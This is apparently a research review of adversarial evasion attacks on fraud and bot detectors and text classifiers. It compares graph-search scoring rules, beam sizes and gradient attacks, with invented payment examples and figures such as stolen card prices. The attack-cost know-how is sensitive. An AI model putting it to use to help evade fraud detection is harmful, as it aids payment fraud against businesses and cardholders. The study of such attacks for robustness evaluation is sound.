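This rule solved 66 of 180 tasks from a planning competition, while BEES solved 60 and potential search solved 52. Potential search did far better on some problems, such as the card game FreeCell, where it solved 65 of 80 instances and the new rule solved 41.

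### Potential search on the fraudulent payment

The three-feature example, where a payment needs 10 points to pass, shows how much the choice of heuristic matters. Suppose the budget is $6.50 and the beam size is one.

One possible heuristic is the number of points still missing. Another is the classifier's confidence in the source class (here, fraud). Kireev and colleagues used this confidence when they tested potential search as an alternative to Universal Greedy.

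| First change | Budget left | Points missing | Score from points | Confidence in fraud | Score from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email ($2) | $4.50 | 6 | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Device ($5) | $1.50 | 4 | 2.67 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Card ($6) | $0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the search scores candidates by missing points, the card has the lowest possible score, and the search returns it immediately, for $6. When it scores them by confidence in fraud, the card ranks last. The search picks the email address, drops the alternatives, and then finds that adding either the device or the card would exceed the $6.50 budget. It fails even though the card, one of its first three candidates, was an affordable evasion.

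The cause is that the heuristic is not zero at the decision boundary. An input that already evades has no remaining cost, so its heuristic should be zero, but the confidence in fraud there is still 0.5. This confidence is the missing target confidence, 0.5 − p, plus a constant 0.5. Multiplying a heuristic by a constant does not change the order of the nodes, but adding one can, because the search divides the heuristic by each node's remaining budget. For the card, it divides the constant 0.5 by the last $0.50 of the budget. Using the missing confidence as the heuristic, with zero for inputs that already evade, puts the card first again.

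A larger budget doesn't always lead to a cheaper attack. With confidence in fraud as the heuristic, a budget of $7.50 leads the search to an attack using the email address and device, which costs $7. A budget of $10 leads it to one using the email address and card, which costs $8. The search starts with the card and finds a $6 attack only when the budget is above about $12.30. With missing points as the heuristic, it finds a $6 attack at all of these budgets.

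This example is invented, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur on real data. Its outcome also depends on details of the search. A search with an unlimited queue would eventually return to the card. Testing each new input immediately, as the 2014 version of potential search does, would also find it.

As with A*, the formula that Kireev and colleagues print counts only the price of the latest change, whereas Stern and colleagues subtract everything spent so far from the budget. An attacker who has spent $20 of $30 and considers a $5 change would have $5 left, but the printed formula gives $25. This doesn't affect the first step in the example, but on longer paths it makes the search greedier than the remaining money justifies.

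Missing points are a better heuristic here, but they only roughly fit the rule's assumption that the random factor X, now the price per missing point, follows the same distribution at every node. After the email address has changed, the cheapest way to gain the other 6 points is to change the device, at $0.83 per point. After the device has changed, changing the email address gains the last 4 points at $0.50 each. With real prices the gap can be much wider, because once a payment's ten-cent changes are used up, the only change left may be a $20 card.

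The tighter of the two dollar bounds for A*, which counts only the unused changes, accounts for this. It is $3.60 for the payment with a new email address (6 points at the card's rate) and $2 for the payment with a new device. Because the bound is in dollars, the search can also discard the payment with the new device immediately, since the $5 already spent plus at least $2 more exceeds the $6.50 budget.

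## Which scoring rule evades most often, and how fast?

The most direct evidence comes from one experiment, in which Kireev and colleagues ran Universal Greedy and three rival scoring rules against the same classifiers, with the same prices and a beam size of one. Universal Greedy had the highest success rate, or came within a fraction of a point of it, in every test. Most of its leads were small, and the only large one is hard to reconcile with the prices in the paper.

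### The classifiers and the budgets

The researchers used two of their three data sets. IEEECIS holds about 600,000 card payments, in which the attacker can change only the device type ($0.10), email domain ($0.20) and card type ($20). The first two prices reflect effort more than money, since software can fake a device in moments, while someone usually has to register a new email address by hand. TwitterBot holds more than 3,400 accounts, and the attacker can buy likes, retweets, tweets and replies.

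For each data set they trained a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data. On IEEECIS these models were right 62%, 83% and 77% of the time. All the published success rates are averages over the three models.

The attacker had one of four budgets: low, high, equal to the gain, or none. The gain is the payment amount on IEEECIS and the follower count on TwitterBot, so a bot with 50 followers justifies spending $50.

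The two fixed budgets on IEEECIS, $10 and $30, differ only in whether the attacker can afford to change the card. The $30 budget covers all three changes (card, device and email address), which together cost $20.30. The $10 budget covers only the device and email address, and a $1 budget would allow the same changes.

### The four rules in one notation

The paper defines every rule in terms of f, the classifier's score for the positive class, but the signs are inconsistent. Universal Greedy and Basic Greedy give higher scores to changes that raise f, while the other two rules give higher scores to changes that lower it. The error is probably only in the formulas, because a rule that moved away from the target class would be unlikely to perform about as well as the others.

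The table restates the rules in terms of target confidence p, where x is the original input, v the current one, t the candidate and ε the budget. The last column shows the amount spent under each rule in the three-feature example, with a budget of $10 and, for the A*-style rule, a weight λ of 1.

| Rule | Score (lowest first) | Pays in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Greedy | −(p(t) − p(v)) / c(v, t) | $6 |
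| A*-style | c(v, t) + λ · (1 − p(t)) | $7 |
| Potential search | (1 − p(t)) / (ε − c(v, t)) | $8 |
| Basic Greedy | −p(t) / c(x, t) | $8 |

### Success and speed

Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent, with success per unit of time in brackets. The paper does not name the unit. Potential search has no entry in the last column because its formula needs a budget.

IEEECIS:

| Rule | $10 | $30 | Gain | No budget |
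|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Greedy | 45.32 (3.78) | 56.57 (4.80) | 56.22 (2.53) | 68.20 (2.06) |
| A*-style | 42.37 (3.29) | 55.62 (3.83) | 55.34 (1.89) | 53.47 (1.15) |
| Potential search | 45.32 (3.78) | 55.14 (4.01) | 56.18 (2.26) | – |
| Basic Greedy | 42.37 (3.21) | 55.46 (3.86) | 55.38 (2.01) | 53.82 (1.16) |

TwitterBot:

| Rule | $1,000 | $10,000 | Gain | No budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
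| Universal Greedy | 80.24 (208.95) | 85.35 (205.76) | 21.63 (64.99) | 87.00 (205.31) |
| A*-style | 77.56 (206.33) | 84.45 (201.93) | 20.29 (62.25) | 86.25 (201.31) |
| Potential search | 79.95 (205.85) | 85.19 (203.18) | 21.48 (63.76) | – |
| Basic Greedy | 80.40 (210.20) | 85.04 (206.20) | 21.63 (64.32) | 86.85 (204.96) |

When there was a budget, the choice of scoring rule made little difference. The widest gap was 2.95 points, on IEEECIS at $10, where Universal Greedy and potential search tied for first and the other two tied for last.

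To see how such a split arises, suppose a payment's target confidence is 0.40. A new device would raise it to 0.46, and a new email address would raise it to 0.55, which is enough to evade.

| Rule | Score of device ($0.10) | Score of email ($0.20) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Greedy | −0.60 | −0.75 | Email |
| A*-style, λ = 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 | Device |
| Potential search, ε = $10 | 0.055 | 0.046 | Email |
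| Basic Greedy | −4.6 | −2.75 | Device |

The A*-style rule and Basic Greedy pass over a successful evasion to save ten cents. They still succeed if the new device and the new email address together also evade the model, but a model with interactions between features may block that combination.

Potential search tied for first place with Universal Greedy, the rule that weighs each gain against its price. With a $10 budget and prices of $0.10 and $0.20, the remaining budget is $9.90 or $9.80, so potential search ranks candidates almost purely by confidence. Its tie therefore casts some doubt on the value of weighing price. The experiment did not include a rule that ignored price altogether, which would have been a useful fifth rule to test.

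With a $30 budget, potential search had the lowest success rate of the four. This is consistent with its weakness in the three-feature example, where it divides the detector's confidence in fraud by the remaining budget. A new card leaves $10 and a new device leaves $29.90, so potential search tries the card first only if the card cuts the confidence to about a third of what the device would leave. It therefore tries the device before any card that only just evades the detector.

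On TwitterBot, the differences within each column are all close to multiples of 0.15 points, which is about how much one account on one model would shift the average if the attack ran on some 220 accounts per model. If so, Basic Greedy's 0.16-point lead at $1,000 and Universal Greedy's lead over potential search at $10,000 each amount to a single account. The A*-style rule's deficit at $1,000 comes to about 19 accounts out of 670, which is less likely to be chance. Kireev and colleagues wrote in the conference version of the paper that Universal Greedy gave the best results "in all settings", but in the extended version they wrote "in the majority of settings".

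A rule can raise its success per unit of time either by succeeding more often or by stopping sooner. Dividing each rule's success rate by its success per unit of time gives a rough measure of how long it took. By that measure, the four rules' times on TwitterBot were within about 2% of each other. On IEEECIS, Universal Greedy was usually faster than the other three. The A*-style rule took 7% longer than Universal Greedy with a $10 budget, 23% longer with $30 and 40% longer with no budget, and Basic Greedy was similar. Potential search took the same time as Universal Greedy with a $10 budget and 17% longer with $30.

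None of these attacks is quick in absolute terms. Kireev and colleagues said in their NDSS talk that the graph search takes 1 to 10 seconds per example.

### Adding dollars to confidence

The A*-style rule has none of the guarantees of A*. It adds a cost in dollars to a number between 0 and 1, and the weight λ sets the exchange rate between them. With λ = 1, going from certain detection to certain evasion is worth one dollar.

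In the three-feature example, changing the card alone would evade for $6. The first scores are 2.82 for the email address ($2), 5.73 for the device ($5) and 6.50 for the card, so the search changes the email address and drops the other two candidates. The device then scores 5.50 and the card 6.27, so the search adds the device, bringing the total to $7. It would start with the card only if λ were above about 12.6. That threshold would be about 1,260 if prices were in cents, whereas the other three rules rank changes in the same order in any currency.

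On IEEECIS, a new card costs $19.80 more than a new email address. With a weight λ below 19.8, the A*-style rule can't rank the card first, even if the card guarantees evasion and the email address guarantees detection. The paper does not state the value of λ, so the rule's results may reflect a poor weight as much as a poor rule.

Basic Greedy has a similar bias towards cheap changes, though it has no weight to tune. A $0.10 device that leaves the target confidence at 0.01 scores 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1 per dollar, while a $20 card that makes evasion certain scores 1 / 20 = 0.05. Both rules therefore try cheap changes first, almost regardless of what those changes achieve. Their success rates on IEEECIS never differ by more than 0.35 points, which would fit a small λ.

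Universal Greedy, by contrast, can turn to the card at once if the device and the email address do nothing.

### The puzzle of the unlimited budget

On IEEECIS, the A*-style rule's evasion rate fell from 55.62% with a $30 budget to 53.47% with no budget, and Basic Greedy's fell from 55.46% to 53.82%. Removing the budget should not lower these rates, since every evasion affordable at $30 is still affordable.

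A greedy search can do worse with more money because a budget also removes tempting dead ends. In another invented case, a payment starts with a target confidence of 0.10 and the fraudster can make three changes, none of which can be undone:

| Change | Price | New target confidence | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | $12 | 0.46 | 0.030 |
| Email address | $1 | 0.12 | 0.020 |
| Device | $5 | 0.14 | 0.008 |

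Changing the email address and the device together reaches 0.60, but the detector blocks every combination that includes the new phone number. With no budget limit, Universal Greedy changes the phone number first and never evades. With a $10 limit, it cannot afford the phone number, so it changes the email address, then the device, and evades for $6.

Pruning of this kind cannot explain the two falls. At the published prices, no combination costs more than $20.30, so a $30 budget prunes nothing. The $30 column and the last column should therefore be identical for any rule whose formula leaves out the budget.

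Universal Greedy shows the same discrepancy on a larger scale and in the other direction. Its success rate rises from 56.57% with a $30 budget to 68.20% with no budget, and its implied running time almost triples. Yet every evasion it found without a budget must have cost $20.30 or less, so a $30 budget would have covered them all. When Universal Greedy kept 10 or 100 candidates, its success rate was about 56% both with $30 and with no budget, as the prices imply it should be.

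The paper gives no reason. Perhaps the code counts the cost of every change along the path, including changes the search later replaces, so that a second new card would push the total past $30, but the published pseudocode doesn't work that way. The two columns may also come from different samples of payments.

Whatever the cause, Universal Greedy's lead of more than 14 points without a budget is the most impressive result in the comparison but also the least trustworthy. On TwitterBot, the best and worst rules differed by only 0.75 points in the same test without a budget.

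### How close to the minimum?

Kireev and colleagues tested whether Universal Greedy spends more than necessary by comparing the cost of its evasions on IEEECIS with the minimum found by uniform-cost search. Against TabNet, its evasions cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all three models, the mean ratio was 1.80 and the median was 1, so at least half of the evasions had the lowest possible cost. A few cost more than 100 times the minimum.

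The prices explain this odd distribution. An evasion on IEEECIS costs $0.10, $0.20 or $0.30 if it leaves the card alone, and between $20 and $20.30 if it changes the card. A search pays at most three times the minimum unless it buys an unneeded card, which raises the ratio to at least about 67 ($20 instead of $0.30). No ratio between 3 and about 67 is possible, so an evasion that costs over 100 times the minimum must include a card that the attacker didn't need.

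Such mistakes must be rare, because with an average of 1.80 they can occur in no more than about 1.2% of evasions, even if each one multiplied the cost by only 67. They would also rarely leave the attacker with a loss, since the average evasion of TabNet on this data set brought in $125 after costs.

One sequence of steps could produce a factor of just over 100. A new email address would be enough by itself, for $0.20, but the search tries a new device first because it offers more confidence per dollar. Adding the new email address to the new device then fails, and the search ends up with a new device and a new card for $20.10. The search had already scored the successful email address in its first expansion, so it would have avoided this mistake if it had tested new inputs immediately and kept the cheapest evasion.

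Greedy search may come so close to the minimum here because one or two changes are often enough. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) attacked a different kind of system, one that infers a program from a few sample inputs and outputs. When a single corrupted example could change the result, greedy search found the attack. On tasks that no single edit could break, an exact search succeeded with two edits but greedy search failed, because the first edit appeared to have no effect until the second was made. The paper calls a failed greedy attack "weak evidence" of robustness, and the same caution applies to a fraud detector that Universal Greedy fails to evade.

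### How far the results carry

The IEEECIS graph is small. With, say, 60 email domains, four card brands and five device types, a payment would have only 1,200 versions. Kireev and colleagues say that their search algorithms need thousands of model queries per example, so an attacker could try every version with about the same effort and be certain of finding the cheapest evasion. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026), which looks for groups of features whose removal undermines a prediction, uses exhaustive search to check its greedy method on small problems. A scoring rule is more useful on graphs that are too large to search exhaustively.

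The third data set, HomeCredit, would have been a better test. It has 28 changeable features, and their prices are far apart:

| Price | Features |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | Five, such as the hour of the application |
| $1 per dollar added | Income |
| $10 | Four, all to do with phones |
| $100 | Thirteen, such as occupation and type of housing |
| $1,000 | Education, family status and having children |
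| $10,000 per deal | Credit scores from outside agencies |

With this many prices, a rule that weighs gain against cost should differ most from one that doesn't. The researchers ran Universal Greedy on HomeCredit, with a limit of 100 iterations per application, but left the data set out of their comparison of scoring rules.

Averaging over the models also hides differences between them. On IEEECIS, the attack evaded TabNet for close to 100% of test payments, while its success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 points lower. If TabNet was near 100% at the $30 budget, the other two models must have averaged about 35%. The scoring rules can hardly differ on a model that nearly every attack evades, so a 3-point gap in the average could be a 9-point gap on one model and no gap on the others. The average therefore doesn't show how much the choice of rule matters against boosted trees.

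The published comparison has no confidence intervals or results from repeated training runs. It also tests the A*-style rule and potential search with only one heuristic, the confidence in the source class, and potential search might have done better with the missing confidence instead. It gives success and time for each rule but not average cost. The A*-style rule and Basic Greedy favour low-cost changes, so they may have found lower-cost evasions when they succeeded.

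For an attacker with a budget and a model like these, Universal Greedy is still a sensible default. It needs no weight, works without a budget, and was never far behind the best rule. There is only weak evidence that it beats a simple ranking by confidence.

### Later uses of the attack

The attack itself has had at least one second outing. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, used it to test models on IEEECIS and two further data sets, one with a million applications for bank accounts and credit and the other with about 20 million simulated card transactions. Two of the authors had worked on the original attack. These are some of their results for models without any defence:

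| Data set and budget | Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS, $10 | Random forest | 83.6% | 48.0% |
| IEEECIS, $10 | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 81.2% | 53.9% |
| Bank applications, $1 | Random forest | 72.3% | 42.8% |
| Card transactions, $100 | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 83.1% | 69.9% |

So the attack also works on models and data its designers had not tuned it for. The prices were also more detailed. A yahoo.com address costs $0.12, an earthlink.net address costs $50 because it requires a contract with an internet provider, and some domains are no longer available at any price. Stolen Visa and Mastercard cards cost $20, and rarer brands cost $25.

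Under the original prices, every new email domain cost $0.20, so a scoring rule could distinguish domains only by confidence. Under the new prices, it must weigh a more convincing address against its $50 price. This was a good reason to compare the four rules again, but the paper used the attack only as a measuring tool.

It repeats the figure of 1 to 10 seconds per example. At that speed, one pass over 100,000 training examples would take between 28 hours and 12 days.

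Nobody appears to have published a replication of the scoring-rule comparison, and later benchmarks have mostly measured something else. *TabularBench* (2024) caps the attacker's L2 distance at values between 0.25 and 5 and uses variants of *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024). Zeng and colleagues used the IEEECIS payments again in 2026 and repeated their tests with three random seeds, which the scoring-rule comparison did not do, but they did not assign costs to the changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded in their review that researchers still do not clearly understand what makes gradient-free attacks effective on tabular data under realistic constraints.

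## Does keeping more candidates in a beam help?

Keeping more candidates helps when the top-ranked change leads to a dead end and a lower-ranked one leads to evasion. In the three-feature example with a budget of $6.50, a search that ranks changes by raw points per dollar and has a beam size of one buys the email address and then can't afford anything else. With a beam size of two, it also keeps the card, which ranks second. When the email address fails again, the search takes the card from the queue and evades the detector for $6.

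The required beam size depends on the scoring rule. Universal Greedy ranks the card first, so it needs only one candidate. Basic Greedy needs two. The A*-style rule with λ = 1 and potential search with confidence in fraud as its heuristic both need three.

### Two kinds of beam

Kireev and colleagues use a single queue for the whole search, so a payment with one change may compete for a place with payments that have three. Textbook beam search, as *Rectangle Search* (2023) defines it, expands every node it has kept at one depth, pools their children and keeps the best B for the next depth. Inputs therefore compete only with others the same number of steps from the original.

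Universal Greedy's score covers only the latest change, so it suits neither kind of beam well. This does no harm with a beam size of one, where all the candidates come from the same input, but a larger beam compares steps taken from different inputs. Suppose one payment has a target confidence of 0.45 after a $1 change that added 0.01, and another has a confidence of 0.12 after a $1 change that added 0.04. The second payment ranks higher, although the first has almost evaded the detector. An attacker with a larger beam could instead rank candidates by their total gain per dollar, (p(t) − p(x)) / c(x, t), where x is the original input.

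In a single queue, the score also tends to favour inputs that already have several changes. In the three-feature example, a new device gains 0.039 in confidence per dollar on the original payment but 0.064 once the email address has changed. The children of the node just expanded can therefore push out of the beam the alternatives that its larger size was meant to keep.

### Beam sizes of 1, 10 and 100

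Kireev and colleagues tested Universal Greedy with three beam sizes on the IEEECIS card payments and averaged the results over the same three models they used to compare scoring rules. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, with success per unit of time in brackets.

| Beam size | $10 | $30 | Gain | No budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.32 (3.78) | 56.57 (4.80) | 56.22 (2.53) | 68.20 (2.06) |
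| 10 | 45.32 (2.14) | 56.01 (2.25) | 55.65 (1.31) | 56.01 (1.15) |
| 100 | 45.32 (0.66) | 56.53 (0.65) | 56.18 (0.65) | 56.53 (0.66) |

The paper describes the success rates as "equal up to the percentage point" for all beam sizes, which is true of the first three columns. Without a budget, however, the larger beams do about 12 points worse, and the paper doesn't explain why. The 68.20% for a beam size of one again looks like the wrong figure. A $30 budget already covers every possible change, so a real gap should also appear at $30.

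The small size of the graph probably explains why beam size matters so little elsewhere. A $10 budget doesn't cover a new card, so a payment with 60 possible email domains and five device types has only 300 versions. Even with a beam size of one, the search can also change its first choices, because the algorithm can replace one new email address with another. It never expands the same version twice, and it had a limit of 100,000 iterations on this data set, so if its first attempts fail, it can go on to try many of the versions that a larger beam would have kept.

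The paper states that larger beams took longer, but not in proportion to their size. Judging by the two figures in each cell, at $10 a beam size of 10 took 1.8 times as long as a beam size of one, and a beam size of 100 took 5.7 times as long. At $30, the factors were 2.1 and 7.4. Beam size limits how many nodes can wait in the queue, not how many the search expands. If the first node tried evades the detector, the search does the same work at any beam size. On a small graph, a search with a beam size of 100 may run out of new nodes long before it does 100 times the work of a search with a beam size of one.

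These running times are imprecise. For a beam size of 10, the implied time nearly doubles when the $30 budget is removed, although the two searches should do identical work. A beam size of one is still clearly the best choice for these payments, because the larger beams took longer and found no more evasions.

### Why a larger beam can do worse

A larger beam isn't guaranteed to find everything a smaller one finds. In the following invented case, all changes cost the same, none can be undone, and the search ranks payments by target confidence. The detector blocks every payment from a new device.

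| Changes | Target confidence |
|---|---|
| Email | 0.20 |
| Device | 0.18 |
| Phone | 0.10 |
| Address | 0.10 |
| Device and phone | 0.35 |
| Device and address | 0.33 |
| Email and phone | 0.30 |
| Email and address | 0.22 |
| Email and device | 0.19 |
| Email, phone and address | 0.55 |

With a beam size of one, the search changes the email address, then the phone number, then the address, and evades detection. A textbook beam of two keeps two payments at the first level, one with a new email address and one with a new device. At the second level, the two best payments both have a new device, so the beam drops the one with a new email address and phone number. Every payment the search can reach from there has a new device, so the search fails.

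The single queue used by Kireev and colleagues would succeed here with the same beam size of two. It expands the email change first, and two of the resulting payments then outrank the device change and push it out of the queue. If the evasion had required a new device, the search would have missed it.

In *Beam Search*, Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022) measured how often a larger beam gives a worse result. They solved 100 instances of the 15-puzzle with every beam size from 30 to 1,000, and counted the sizes at which the solution cost more than with a beam one node smaller. This happened at 30% of sizes on average, ranging from 5% to 44% across puzzles. Larger beams still tended to give lower costs, but adding a single node did not reliably improve a particular solution.

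A wider beam can lead to a higher-cost solution when it admits nodes that displace better ones. These are called cuckoo nodes, because cuckoo chicks push other eggs out of the nest. The stopping rule can have the same effect. Beam search stops at the first level where it finds a solution, while a narrower beam may miss that solution and find a lower-cost one further down.

Their remedy, an algorithm called monobeam, numbers the places in the beam. The search fills place 1 at the next level from the children of the node in place 1 only. It fills place 2 from the remaining children of the nodes in places 1 and 2, and so on. The first B places therefore hold the same nodes however many places follow them. In the example above, place 1 holds the email address, then the email address and phone number, and then the evasion. Place 2 holds payments with a new device, which can no longer displace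 the nodes in place 1.

The search also continues until no node in the beam could lead to a lower-cost solution. Lemons and colleagues proved that a larger beam then never returns a higher-cost solution than a smaller one, provided the heuristic is admissible. An attacker who wants any evasion within a budget needs only the numbered places, which ensure that a larger beam finds an evasion whenever a smaller one does. This holds even if the search ranks nodes by target confidence, which is not an admissible heuristic.

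An ordinary record of visited nodes would also break the guarantee, because if place 2 reached a payment first, place 1 could not use it later. Monobeam therefore stops only the place that reached a node, and the places after it, from using that node again. Attacks on tabular data would often run into this problem, since making the same changes in a different order produces the same payment.

The guarantee prevents the search from choosing the best children of the whole beam. On the ordinary 15-puzzle, monobeam generally found higher-cost solutions than beam search at the smallest beam sizes and took longer, but the difference disappeared as the beam grew.

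Unequal costs cause a much bigger problem. In a version of the puzzle where moving a tile costs its number, a standard beam of 100 typically found solutions with 25,533 moves, at an average cost of 85,843. When Lemons and colleagues ranked nodes by the estimated total number of moves instead of total cost, the solutions had 86 moves and cost 622. An attack on a few dozen features would rarely take so many unnecessary steps. But a beam that ranks payments mainly by cost can fill up with ten-cent changes and drop the $20 card that the attacker needs.

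### Evidence from text attacks

An attack on text has far more combinations to search than an attack on card payments. A 20-word review with five substitutes for each word has 6²⁰ versions, about 3.7 quadrillion. Researchers have therefore tested beams more thoroughly on text classifiers than on tabular ones, although the older studies attacked models that are long out of date.

An early example is *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an attack that changes single characters in news articles. It requires white-box access because it uses the model's gradient to estimate the effect of every possible character change at once. Each node therefore needs only one forward and one backward pass, instead of a query for every possible change. With a beam size of 10 and changes limited to 10% of the characters, the attack fooled a classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when the wrong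 class had to reach a confidence of 0.9. Greedy search did worse, especially when the required confidence was high.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) made a more careful comparison in *Searching for a Search Method*. Earlier papers had often introduced a new search method together with a new set of allowed changes, so it was unclear which had raised the success rate. Yoo and colleagues compared the methods on three fixed search spaces, each with its own source of substitute words and limits on how far the meaning could drift. The searches could change each word only once.

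The table gives their results for BERT, a language model from 2018, with substitutes from the WordNet dictionary. The figures in brackets are average queries per successful attack. Word ranking is a faster greedy method that deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, then replaces words in order of importance. A particle swarm keeps a population of candidates and combines them.

| Texts | Greedy | Beam size 8 | Word ranking | Particle swarm |
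|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (long) | 63.2% (1,480) | 67.3% (9,674) | 54.3% (238) | 74.9% (28,971) |
| Movie reviews (short) | 59.4% (69) | 65.8% (303) | 54.0% (40) | 65.4% (2,078) |
| Sentence pairs (short) | 49.6% (19) | 52.6% (49) | 46.7% (30) | 51.9% (975) |

Yoo and colleagues ran 15 such comparisons, including tests on an older type of network. A beam size of eight had a higher success rate than greedy search in all of them, by 0.2 to 6.4 points, averaging 2.1. About three quarters of that average gain came from increasing the beam from one candidate to four. The success rate never fell when the beam grew from four to eight, so any losses on individual texts were too few to lower the average.

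The beam of eight used between 1.6 and 6.8 times as many queries as greedy search. The factor stays below eight partly because the first step has only one text to expand at any beam size. The increase was therefore smaller on short texts, where a few changes are often enough.

In return, the beam also found slightly smaller changes. On the Yelp reviews in the table, it replaced 4.46% of words on average, compared with 4.76% for greedy search. If every substitution had the same cost, the attack's total cost would be about 6% lower.

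Yoo and colleagues also limited the number of queries. On both sets of reviews, word ranking did well when the limit was low, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. They recommended word ranking when time is short or the text is long, and beam search or particle swarm optimization otherwise. They also suggested that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy search performs almost as well as beam search.

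*BeamAttack* used much larger beams. Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024), in *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*, developed it for a competition on fooling misinformation detectors and came second. It works through words in order of importance, and at each step the beam holds different choices of substitutes. On 30 texts, the attack's scores rose consistently as the beam size increased from 10 to 100. A beam of 100 needed 16,500 queries per text, so they settled on 60.

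That test increased both the beam size and the number of substitutes considered for each word. In a separate test with the beam size fixed at 40, considering more substitutes helped only slightly, so the larger beam probably accounts for most of the improvement. The competition had no query limit. Against BERT on rumours, BeamAttack succeeded on 80% of texts with about 10,600 queries each, while BERT-ATTACK, a greedy method, succeeded on 44% with about 770.

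### Equal query budgets

With a fixed number of queries, a search with a larger beam can make fewer changes. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, compared attacks at limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries. They chose 50 as the standard because social media sites are thought to allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. BeamAttack, with a beam size of 10 and 10 substitutes per word, showed its advantage only at 250 queries.

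The first level takes 10 queries and each further level takes 100. A limit of 50 queries therefore runs out during the second level, and a limit of 250 covers at most three levels, even before counting the queries needed to rank the words. Przybyła and colleagues' attack uses a beam size of five and takes its changes from paraphrases written by a language model, so it has fewer changes to test.

Recent comparisons also show that the best attack at one query limit may not be the best at another. In one test in *LBA* (2026), TextBugger succeeded on 42% of texts at the lowest limit, compared with 26% for TextFooler, which uses word ranking. At the highest limit, TextFooler succeeded on 96% and TextBugger on 78%. In *PivotAttack* (2026), the proposed attack's lead over the other attacks tended to grow as the limit rose from 50 to 500 queries. A beam size that works well with thousands of queries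 may therefore be a poor choice for an attacker who has only 50.

### When should beam size matter?

The strongest reason to keep more candidates is that features can interact. In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, a beam of 32 succeeded on all 60 two-edit tasks where greedy search failed. But each task had only 18 or 21 possible first edits, so the beam kept them all and was in effect an exhaustive search. The result doesn't show how well a smaller beam would do.

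Suppose an attacker can change 28 features, each to one alternative value, and only one pair of changes evades the detector. If no single change affects the score, the search ranks the single changes arbitrarily. A standard beam search of width 10 then has about a 60% chance of keeping at least one of the two changes it needs, and it uses up to 253 queries to test the first two levels. Testing every single change and every pair takes 406 queries and is certain to succeed, so exhaustive search is the better choice for pairs.

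The exhaustive search takes 3,682 queries with three interacting changes and 24,157 with four. A beam then becomes more useful, but only if partial combinations raise the score enough to stay in it. Otherwise, the search may drop them at any practical beam size.

Beam size should also matter more when a single change takes up much of the budget, as in the $6.50 example. An attacker with a larger budget can often recover from a poor first change by making another. Testing early, though, fixes that particular failure with less work than a larger beam.

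The HomeCredit loan applications combine all of these conditions, but Kireev and colleagues left them out of the beam-size test for feasibility reasons. Their results therefore come from problems where a larger beam could help less.

An evaluator can start with a beam of one candidate, double it for inputs that still have no evasion or only a high-cost one, and keep the lowest-cost evasion from all the runs. This avoids having to choose one beam size in advance, and the result can't get worse as the beam grows. If the work in each run is roughly proportional to its beam size, all the runs together take less than twice as long as the last one.

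## How does graph search compare with gradient, evolutionary and solver-based attacks?

The best-performing attack depends largely on how the experiment measures cost. Universal Greedy beat a gradient attack when the budget was in dollars and the attacker could change three categorical features. When the budget was a distance spread over dozens or hundreds of features, graph search lost to gradient and evolutionary attacks. For tree ensembles, a solver can find an exact minimum-cost evasion.

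### Following the gradient

A neural network's gradient shows how a small change in each input feature would affect the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly shifts the input in the direction that raises the classifier's error, moving it back to the nearest allowed point whenever it leaves the allowed region. Each step needs only one gradient, however many features there are, whereas a graph search needs a query for every neighbour of the node it expands.

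To give PGD a budget in dollars, Kireev and colleagues defined the allowed region by a weighted L1 cost:

Σᵢ wᵢ · |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here δᵢ is the change in feature i, wᵢ is its price per unit and ε is the budget. Switching a category completely counts as one unit, at the price of the cheapest alternative. If a proposed change is over budget, the projection shrinks each part of it in proportion to its price:

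δᵢ becomes sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − λ · wᵢ, 0)

with λ just large enough to bring the total down to ε.

Suppose a fraudster has $10, and a new device costs $0.10, a new email address $0.20 and a new card $20. Let each feature run from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully switched). A gradient step gives 0.3 of a device, 0.5 of an email address and 0.8 of a card, which would cost $16.13. Projecting this onto the budget barely alters the first two and cuts the card to 0.49, for a total of $10. The fraudster can't buy 49% of a card, so the value has to be rounded. Rounding down keeps the old card, and rounding up costs $20, which is over budget. Graph search avoids this problem because every node is already a feasible payment.

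The relaxed cost can also be too low. If the cheapest new email address costs $0.12, the relaxation prices a $50 address at $0.12 as well. The relaxation works better for nonlinear prices on numeric features, provided that a change of scale makes them linear, as with a price such as the logarithmic one for a better credit score.

Kireev and colleagues compared a PGD attack with Universal Greedy on TabNet, because PGD needs a differentiable model. They ran PGD with 100 steps and with 1,000, and tested two fixed budgets and one equal to the gain. On the IEEECIS card-payment data, Universal Greedy had a higher success rate and a lower average cost at every budget. The paper plots these margins but gives no figures for them, and reports only that the TwitterBot results were equivalent.

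The researchers could not compare graph search like for like with earlier gradient attacks because those attacks used a different cost model. The closest one lets features change more if they correlate weakly with the outcome, regardless of what the changes would cost a fraudster. The researchers therefore built their own PGD baseline, inspired by that attack.

The card payments also suited graph search unusually well. All three changeable features are categorical, so PGD's changes can be lost when they are rounded to valid categories. In the published pseudocode, the length of a PGD step also depends on the budget in dollars, although the category columns only run from 0 to 1. Stating the same amounts in cents would make each step a hundred times longer. A better-tuned gradient attack might have been more successful. TwitterBot, where the features are numeric, was probably the fairer test.

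### Evolving a population

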